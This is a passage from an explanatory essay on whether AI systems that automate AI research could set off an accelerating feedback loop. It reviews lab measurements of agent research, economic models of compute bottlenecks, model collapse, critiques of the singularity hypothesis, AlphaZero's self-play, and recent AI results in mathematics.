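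In this task, the model edits the code, runs it, times it and tries again without human involvement. On this narrow range of work, the newer model does much better than a skilled person does in a working day. But the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, and Anthropic warns against treating the result as a speed-up of real training. By contrast, AlphaEvolve's 23% gain was on code that engineers already had good reason to optimise. METR (2026) makes the same general point about research benchmarks, that an agent might do very well on textbook problems but add little to the highly tuned methods of a leading laboratory.

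The test also starts from the same code each time, so the rise from 3 to 52 shows that the later model is much better at this job, but not that the earlier model's work made it better.

Anthropic also tried to measure judgment. It picked 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude on an open-ended problem, had taken a wrong turn. It gave various Claude models the work up to that point and asked them to suggest a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64%.

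The researchers' choices at these moments were easy to beat. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview's win rates are 64% on the first group and 20% on the second, it would win half of all comparisons only if about 68% of researchers' decisions were as weak as those in the first group. The judge also had information about the result of the researcher's choice but had to estimate the result of Claude's, because nobody tried it. Both models were tested on the same moments, so the rise from 51% to 64% is more informative than either number alone. People still ran the real sessions, and no suggestion from this test was used to develop a later model.

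The most striking result involves almost a complete research project. Anthropic asked several Claude agents, working in parallel, how a weaker AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. The measure was how much they recovered of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{score achieved} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}{\text{score with correct answers} - \text{weak supervisor's score}}$$

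The agents recovered 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and the strong model's score after training on correct answers. Two human researchers had recovered about 23% in roughly a week. If the weak supervisor scored 60 and the strong model scored 80, recovering 97% of the gap would mean a score of 79.4, and recovering 23% would mean 64.6.

The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, as much as two people would work in ten 40-hour weeks, and used about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. The agents therefore ran most of one round of research themselves, but their method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where it would have to work to help improve the next Claude.

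### Inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August, agents given ordinary work by the company's researchers were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of a human researcher. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the time people worked. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

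A follow-up in November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), looked at how often agents succeed. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these estimates for tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

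Agents' success rates varied widely around the average. From August to mid-October, they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Suppose a team delegates only the two kinds of work just mentioned, and the success rates stay at 79% for monitoring and 25% for the other. If monitoring grows from 30% of the tasks to 70%, the team's overall success rate rises from 41% to 63%, although the agents have not improved. If researchers instead respond to better agents by giving them harder work, the overall rate can understate the improvement. The doubling between March and October is therefore believable evidence of progress, but it does not reliably show how much the agents improved.

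Most of the steps that agents perform alone are still in the middle of the research process. In the six months before September's report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what agents wrote. People still set research priorities, chose which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system.

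The number of experiments per researcher was also the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. But the company's computing power had grown a lot too, which would probably have led to more experiments even without agents. Neither report shows how much sooner a new model arrived because of the previous one.

In July, OpenAI said that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). This is an example of one AI model speeding up the development of another. But Luna was not a more capable successor to Sol, so the example provides little evidence about whether the next round of improvement would be faster.

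### When nobody supplies the score

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know how well agents would do without a fixed target. Benchmarks usually provide a number to improve, whereas a researcher often has to decide what would count as an answer and notice when an approach has failed. Submitting AI-written papers to conferences is another possible test, but reviewing is erratic, and a company can submit many papers and mention only the ones accepted.

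Their alternative, published in August 2026, took its questions from two good papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect changes in the data reaching a model that works with tables. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on the model, and access to chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

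The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify and the writing nearly impenetrable. In the second paper, the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would work.

The agents' engineering was much better. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, but this did not happen. The original authors noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

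Each agent then started with its most ambitious idea, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and abandoned it within ten hours when the test failed. The agent studying personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts, and many of the flaws they listed were the ones the human experts later found most serious. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims but kept the same flawed approach. Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside AI reviewer.

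If AI reviewers are reliable, developers could use them to train AI systems to do better research. But the reviewers never saw a good paper, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewers recognised bad papers or would have rejected any paper.

In these runs, people only supplied the questions, fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for clearer writing. An AI system ran nearly a full round of research, but it left very little of value for another round to build on. The reviewers were interested in one minor result, that training a model only on the style of harmful answers did not make it behave badly in general.

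Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the original software probably didn't cause them. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some.

Feedback helps explain the contrast with Anthropic's 97%. In that project, every experiment returned a number showing how much of the gap the agents had closed. The agents in the August study had no such number, so they had to work out for themselves whether an experiment had failed because of a bad idea or a bad test.

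Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. But "open-ended" can mislead, because such tasks can still have a clear test of success. One was to find out why tens of thousands of training jobs were crashing. Nobody told Claude how to do that, but it would be easy to check whether the jobs had stopped crashing.

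How much this weakness slows AI development depends on what most of the work involves. Anthropic argues that ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are good at this kind of work. If Anthropic is right, AI could speed up most of AI development while people supply the few big ideas. But Kirgis and colleagues say nobody knows how much of the work at leading laboratories depends on open-ended research.

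### A sudden fall in loss

One way around this problem is to ignore who did the work and look at how fast the models improve. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. For a text of $N$ tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A related number, perplexity, is $e^L$. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely options.

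In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity improved by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

AI's growing share of the research could have caused the break, but the timing doesn't fit well. In *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it had a new model, known as Spud, which its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied the ideas its staff had accumulated, and used computing power that earlier models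 had left idle. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks other explanations should have to be more convincing than this one.

OpenAI's figures support gw's view of the start of the acceleration. gw cites outside estimates that a very large training run takes three to four months. A model finished around March would therefore have started training in late 2025, after people had settled most of its design. At the beginning of 2026, the median OpenAI researcher still used coding agents only modestly. Agents could have contributed more to the models that followed, but with only 13 data points, all from one company, we can't separate their contribution from the effect of catching up.

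Broader measures of capability don't show the same break. The Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR note from December about this mismatch. Two indices that combine many tests, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not. METR tentatively explains the mismatch by suggesting that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text as they work on a problem.

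Loss also doesn't measure everything that makes a model useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI by publishing his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. A laboratory could therefore improve its loss quickly without a matching jump in capability, or improve capability quickly without a matching improvement in loss.

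### Is the speed-up feeding itself?

Anthropic's models have improved faster on ECI since late 2025, and a METR report in November 2026 examined how much AI had contributed. In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who helped produce some of the main estimates of returns to AI research, asks what the report implies for an intelligence explosion. He breaks the feedback loop into three links: more capable AI provides more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI.

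He thinks the evidence for the first link is now much stronger, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour. For the second, he thinks extra labour has made research about twice as fast without a shortage of chips for experiments. This rules out the most pessimistic views about such shortages, although one could still appear later. The third link also looks somewhat stronger, because new methods such as reinforcement learning brought more progress for the same effort.

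Davidson now expects AI to take over AI research sooner than he did before, but he has moved less towards expecting an explosion once that happens. A laboratory that doubles its speed and stays there has gained a great deal, but its feedback loop accelerates only if the extra progress raises its speed further, to three times the original and beyond.

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that coding agents caused the speed-up in Anthropic's models in late 2025. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page begun in 2024, he argues that OpenAI's models sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when they started to improve about twice as fast on ECI. OpenAI had introduced reasoning models that year, which learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited coding agents with that speed-up, because the agents of the time weren't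 good enough. Anthropic's speed-up may have come from the same discovery, made later.

Data from Epoch AI fit this account fairly well. On three of the four measures it examined, progress has been faster than a single straight line would predict. Two separate lines fit those three measures best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, and the reasoning models improved two to three times as fast.

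In Davidson's framework, if extra AI labour did not cause the recent speed-up, each unit of research effort must have produced more progress than expected, which strengthens the third link rather than the first. That would support the loop only if discoveries like large-scale reinforcement learning keep coming, because high returns from a one-off are weak evidence about the next round.

The run in which Zhang and colleagues froze the editor suggests a better test. A laboratory could keep some research teams on last year's agents, give the others each new generation as it arrives, and compare how much the two groups improve the next model. But few laboratories would want to slow down half their staff, and METR has explained how hard it is to get accurate results even from simpler comparisons of researchers working with and without AI.

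OpenAI has surveyed researchers instead. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's staff to keep its agents. If 60 people with agents are as useful as 100 without them, the agents help as much as hiring about two thirds more staff would. The question was hypothetical and the answers are guesses, but repeating the survey for each generation of agents would give some idea of whether their contribution was growing.

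## What could keep the loop slow?

An AI laboratory could hand nearly all its research to AI systems and still speed up progress only a little, because research also needs chips, time, data and people's consent. Some shortages would only slow the loop. Others would end the acceleration but let progress continue at a steady, perhaps high, rate, and a few could stop the loop altogether.

### A hundred times the researchers, the same chips

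AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips. If a laboratory had a hundred times as many researchers and no more chips, each would have a hundredth as much computing power for experiments. They could partly make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully and running smaller ones. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$ (not the $\sigma$ in Burtsev's formula), to measure how well one input can replace another.

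Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with a standard formula:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)\, L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here $F$ is total research effort, $K$ is compute for experiments, $L$ is research labour, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the weight of compute. If $\sigma$ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute sets an upper limit on research effort, however many researchers there are. At exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$, and research effort has no upper limit as labour grows.

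Suppose that compute has a weight of two thirds, roughly its share of OpenAI's research budget, and that $L$ rises from 1 to 100 while $K$ stays at 1.

| $\sigma$ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 20 | None |
| 1 | 4.6 | None |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$, which measures how easily compute can replace researchers, from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that period, and a company that can easily replace people with chips should respond by buying far more compute per employee. From 27 data points, each covering one company in one year, they put $\sigma$ at 2.58. At that value, a company uses six times as much compute per person when pay doubles relative to the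 price of compute.

They then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close in size to the best current AI models. Those AI models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though computation became cheaper. The estimate from this second model was −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

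So a hundredfold increase in labour might multiply research effort by 20 or not increase it at all, and the data are too poor to show which. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, which is a serious problem for the second model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The first model is also fragile, because its estimate fell from above 1 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. Whitfill is also an author of the 2026 paper, which calls the findings inconclusive.

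Whether the software loop can run away depends heavily on the true value of $\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, the loop runs away under the same condition as in Jones's model. If it is below 1, growth can run away only when ideas get easier to find as technology advances. But in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

Better use of small experiments could loosen the limit. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is good enough, the same chips can run a thousand experiments instead of one. Researchers already rely on small experiments, so this helps only if AI is better than people at using them to predict the results of large ones. If AI kept improving at this, the same chips could run more and more useful experiments.

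The hundredfold case also assumes that a hundred copies of one AI researcher are as useful as a hundred different people. *Rebooting the singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) makes roughly that assumption. A commenter on the draft objected that copies of an AI are identical, whereas each new human researcher brings different ideas and training. Kirk-Giannini replied that the copies could retrain and work on different problems, and that a company that hires more and more people has to accept weaker candidates. The commenter then agreed that the first few copies' contributions would add up, but thought that a large company staffed entirely by copies of one engineer would share all her blind spots. The dispute is therefore mainly about large numbers of copies, as in the hundredfold case.

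### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a way round the missing value of $\sigma$. Instead of working out how labour and chips combine, researchers could measure how much total research effort rises when the models improve. In their model, progress in AI capability keeps accelerating without extra people or chips if the product of three numbers is above 1:

1. The growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives about 1.
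2. The extra research effort that comes from a given gain in capability.
3. The gain in capability that comes from a given gain in efficiency. On the ECI scale, this is about 6.5.

The second number must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. A model that scores one ECI point higher than the last, as Claude Opus 4.8 did after Opus 4.7, would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was close to zero or unclear. If productivity quadrupled over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff poll suggests, it rose by about 9% per point. That is already below the threshold, and the real gain was probably smaller, because people tend to overestimate such gains and because labour is only one part of research effort.

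But the recent gain per point could be higher than the average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the recent gain was 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

### Waiting for results

A leading model takes about three months to train, and researchers who think faster can't shorten that if the same chips have to do the same calculations. Ord, writing for Forethought, showed that a singularity is impossible if each round of the loop has a minimum length.

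However, developers can partly choose how long a training run takes. If better algorithms make training three times as efficient, a developer can train a much better model in the planned three months, or a model of the originally planned quality in one month. Shorter runs bring smaller gains but let the next run start sooner. Fine-tuning an existing model is quicker still. Forethought puts the theoretical limit on the pace of progress at about a hundred times the recent rate. Effective compute (computing power multiplied by software efficiency) would then double about once a day instead of every three months. Technical or human obstacles could keep the real maximum much lower.

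Physical experiments are harder to speed up. A chip designer has to wait for a factory to make the test chip, and a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. A laboratory can run a hundred independent experiments at once, but ten one-week experiments take ten weeks if each depends on the result of the one before. Simulations can replace some experiments, but they leave out whatever their makers did not know about, so researchers still have to check important results in the real world.

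### More chips

Better algorithms may also need more chips to be of much use. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that advances in pretraining have raised efficiency by about 1.5 times a year for small models but 2.5 times a year for the largest. They illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

In this formula, $C$ is capability, $A$ is the quality of the algorithms, and $T$ is training compute. If $T$ stays at 10, raising $A$ from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising $A$ from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the developer gets more chips.

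Researchers may have found so many methods that suit large models partly because they expected to have more compute every year. If the supply stopped growing, they would have good reason to look for methods that work better with the compute they already had.

AI could also help produce more chips and better ones. Forethought treats these as two separate feedback loops. Each round of them takes many months or years, while a round of its software loop takes about three months. Forethought also gives very rough estimates of how far each of the three loops could raise effective compute before reaching physical limits.

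| Loop | Work AI would take over | Possible increase in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Mining, construction and factory work, using robots | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI developers can record their own work as training data. Knowledge about chips is harder to collect because much of it passes from one specialist to another inside other companies. Chip production comes last because it needs capable robots.

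A software loop too weak to accelerate alone can still accelerate together with another loop. Suppose that doubling research effort brings only 0.6 doublings of software efficiency. Because this is less than 1, the software loop alone slows down. But if doubling the effort in chip research also brings 0.6 doublings of chip performance, effective compute doubles 1.2 times in all, and the two loops together accelerate. Forethought estimates a chance of about 75% that software and chip technology together would accelerate, compared with 50% for software alone.

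An explosion of this kind would start slowly because each round would have to wait for new chips. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software and chip technology together aren't enough to accelerate progress until AI and robots also build the factories. Progress begins at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and eventually becomes extremely fast. Governments would have more time to notice the explosion and respond than in a software explosion.

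Chips also cost money. Better AI can bring in revenue to buy more of them, and Cunningham and colleagues treat this as another feedback loop. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but most of the money these companies spend still comes from investors. Spending on AI cannot keep multiplying once it makes up a large share of the economy, unless AI also makes the economy grow much faster.

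### Training on a model's own output

Developers may also run out of good human writing to train on. Models can produce more text, but if each new model learns only from the previous model's output, quality tends to fall. Researchers call this model collapse.

When each AI model learns from text written by the last one, rare words and facts tend to disappear first. If one sentence in a thousand contains a certain word, and a new model learns from 1,000 sentences, the chance that none of them contains the word is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37%. In that case the new model never learns the word, and later models can't recover it from that text. Real training sets are far larger, but they contain a huge number of rare facts. A small population can lose a rare gene in the same way, and the regent honeyeaters nearly lost their song when only two males in the zoo still sang it. Mistakes can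 also build up, because each model can copy earlier mistakes and add its own.

The simplest remedy is to keep the human text in the training data, so that each new model has another chance to learn the rare word. Filtering can go further and improve the model. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard mathematics problem on each attempt. If it makes 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 88%. A proof checker can pick out the correct solutions, and the developer can train the next model on those. The repeated attempts are a search, and the checker adds information the model did not have about which attempts were right.

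Interaction can also supply new information. When a model runs a program it has written, an error message can contain information that was not in its training data. Genewein and colleagues think that training on data from such interactions, in simulations and in the real world, might overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly.

These methods depend on a reliable test, which many subjects lack. Filtering can also reduce variety. If nine out of ten correct solutions use the same approach, a less common one may gradually disappear, even if it would have been needed to solve a harder problem.

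Researchers disagree about how serious a shortage of data would be. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. They also cite an analysis suggesting that most new algorithms let models learn more from the data they already have. If Millidge is right, AI would speed up progress mainly by producing better data. Cunningham and colleagues think AI may be able to do much of this work, for example by designing new tasks for reinforcement learning.

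### Review, direction and deliberate limits

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. Better AI lets the same chips do more research and reduces the share of tasks that need people. If that share didn't shrink, the human tasks would increasingly limit the pace of research. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, so it can't show that the whole loop would speed up.

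People review AI's work partly because they don't trust it, and reviewing takes time. A laboratory could let other AI systems do the reviewing, but if those systems miss a mistake, later research may build on it. People also take time to decide which project gets the chips and whether to train a larger model. A week of discussion adds about 8% to a three-month round, but it would make a one-day round eight times as long. As other delays shrink, the delays people cause matter more, and the temptation to leave people out grows.

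Governments and local communities can also limit the loop deliberately. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also point to the Trump administration's reaction to Claude Mythos, after its earlier hands-off approach, as a sign that political barriers deserve more weight. A limit on one company or country can slow the loop there while it continues elsewhere, so stopping it would require a limit on nearly everyone with enough chips and expertise to run it.

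Most of society's delays slow AI's effects more than they slow its improvement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how quickly capabilities improve. They take recursive self-improvement seriously and expect capabilities to keep rising quickly. But even if AI found promising drugs much faster, clinical trials would still take years. They treat such obstacles as problems to study and reduce, for example by asking whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators could work differently.

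In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but were nothing like a superintelligent species. A survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that AI's effects have been slow so far. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

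Slow adoption in other industries doesn't directly slow AI research, because an AI company can use a new model in its own laboratory long before hospitals or law firms do. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most other work that people would pay for. Slow adoption affects research mainly by reducing AI companies' revenue, which leaves them able to buy fewer chips. This matters a lot if research needs more compute, but hardly at all if better software is enough.

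### Slower, steadier or stopped?

The constraints that could do most to the loop come first in this table.

| Constraint | Likely effect | What could overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate limits on development | Stop the loop if nearly all capable developers comply, otherwise slow it | Developers who ignore or escape the limits |
| Training only on unfiltered AI output | Stop improvement and eventually reverse it | Human data, filtering and interaction |
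| Fixed compute for experiments | End the acceleration if $\sigma$ is below 1, otherwise slow it | More chips, or better use of small experiments |
| Essential tasks that only people can do | End the acceleration for as long as they remain | AI learning to do them |
| A minimum length for each round | End the acceleration if the percentage gain per round stays constant | Larger gains in each round |
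| Time to build chip factories | Slow the hardware loops | Robots and faster construction |
| Slow adoption by customers | Reduce the money for chips | Investors, or progress that needs no more chips |

Model collapse is less of a threat in practice, because developers can avoid training only on unfiltered model output. The most important uncertainty for a software explosion is whether compute for experiments would limit it. That depends on $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor. Compute is a bottleneck if $\sigma$ is below 1, and the available estimates fall on both sides of 1.

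### Thorstad's case

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks obstacles like these make sustained explosive growth unlikely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he criticises the claim that self-improving AI would keep accelerating until it was orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human.

Thorstad begins by asking for strong evidence because the claim is so unusual. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. Thorstad compares such models to a 1960 forecast that the world's population would become infinite in 2026. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson answer that a weaker version of the hypothesis is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety.

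Thorstad also argues that ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but by the end of that period, keeping up the pace took about 18 times as much research effort as at the start. The same figures look much better for the hardware loop if AI supplies the effort. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those 43 years while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort brought about five doublings of transistors, close to Forethought's figure for computing power per dollar. If the number of AI researchers doubled every time computing power did, their effort would grow faster than the difficulty of further progress. The return to AI labour alone would be lower, however, because chip research also needs expensive equipment and physical experiments.

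Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks draws on work by Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine tenths of a process can become much faster and the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. But the slow part could shrink. If AI learned to do nine tenths of the slow part as well, the limit would rise to a hundredfold. Even a lasting tenfold increase in the speed of AI research would be a huge change, though not the sustained acceleration that Thorstad argues against.

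Physical limits will certainly end rapid growth at some point. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are about ten atoms wide and that chip factories cost billions of dollars. These facts are better evidence of limits on chips than on software, where Forethought thinks a trillionfold improvement might be possible. That estimate is very uncertain, and AI could hit other obstacles long before improving that much.

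Finally, Thorstad doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to computing power. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. But an intelligence explosion depends on how much research AI can do, and twice as many chips can run twice as many AI researchers, even if none of them is more intelligent. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, measuring capability on a different scale changes two of the three numbers but not their product.

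Thorstad makes a good case that nobody has shown AI could keep accelerating through many orders of magnitude, but his case against a shorter burst is much weaker. In another of Forethought's scenarios, a software explosion slows after raising effective compute about a thousandfold. By Forethought's rough conversion, that is about equal to the jump in capability from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which took OpenAI almost three years.

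## Would a faster loop produce superhuman capability?

AI could outdo people by working faster, working in larger numbers, or thinking better. A faster feedback loop could bring all three, but how much each one helps depends on the task.

### Fast, many or better

A current language model can read several books in a few seconds, so AI is already far faster than any person on some tasks. Developers can also run many copies of a model at once. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. If that continued for a decade, developers could run ten billion copies of a model for every copy they can run now, which is more copies than there are people.

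Thinking better, which Vinge called strong superhumanity, means having ideas that extra time and extra copies would not produce. In 1999, for example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat more than 50,000 people who voted on each of their moves over the internet.

On some tasks, though, running more copies of an AI can make up for the limited ability of each one. If enough copies try a problem that each would seldom solve, one of them will probably succeed, and a proof checker or some other test can pick out the right answer. But more attempts won't help if no copy can form the necessary idea.

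Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. The system must do this on virtually every kind of task, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. This definition lets speed and numbers count. Genewein and colleagues think a large group of human-level AI systems might meet it without any single member being a genius, but they don't know how many kinds of problem such a group could handle.

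### How AlphaZero improved without a teacher

The zebra finch ends up singing roughly as his tutor does because he judges his own song against his tutor's. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, had no tutor. It started with the rules of chess, Go or shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and a neural network with random weights. One round of its loop went like this:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each legal move a probability, and estimates who will win.
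2. A search program plays out the most promising moves and replies, and uses the network to decide which lines to follow and how good the resulting positions are. After a few hundred positions, it usually has a better idea of the best move than the network had at first glance.
3. The program plays a move, and continues against itself until the rules settle who has won.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first impression comes closer to the search's choice and its forecast comes closer to the actual result.
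5. The better network guides the search in the next games.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training reduces the following loss:

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and $v$ is the network's forecast of it. For each move $a$, $p_a$ is the probability the network gave it, and $\pi_a$ is the share of the search that went to it.

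For example, AlphaZero's network might give 60% to capturing a pawn and 10% to a quiet retreat. The search finds that the capture loses the queen four moves later, and raises the retreat to 80%. After training on many such positions, the network tends to prefer the retreat before any search, so the search can look further ahead. The search can also be wrong, but mistaken preferences tend to lose games, and training on the results then corrects the network.

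AlphaZero did not learn from human games, so human skill set no upper limit, and it became superhuman at all three games. But it needed a separate network for each, and the method depended on conditions that seldom occur together outside games. The program could calculate the exact position each move would produce, play millions of games quickly, and always face an opponent of its own strength, and every game had an undisputed result. A company that launches a product cannot repeat the launch a million times, and if sales are poor, it may never find out why. DeepMind's later program MuZero learned its own model of how a game works, but it still needed a clear score.

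Other kinds of work have judges of varying quality.

| Work | What can judge it | What the judge misses |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A program that checks every step | Whether the theorem is interesting |
| Programming | Automatic tests | Faults that no test covers |
| Pretraining a language model | Loss on text kept out of training | How useful the model is |
| Drug development | Clinical trials | Little, but each trial can take years |
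| Business strategy | Profits | Luck and everything else that affected them |
| Writing | Readers | They disagree |

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has the best way to check answers of any field on this list, and AI has improved at it very quickly. Patel (2026) recalls in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that language models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils.

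In autumn 2026, an OpenAI model took 88 hours to solve one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The model proved that a smooth flow pushed by an outside force can break down at a finite time, its speed growing without limit.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) explains that the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from its expected value. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code rather than a paper. The code is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that each step of a proof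 follows from earlier ones. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

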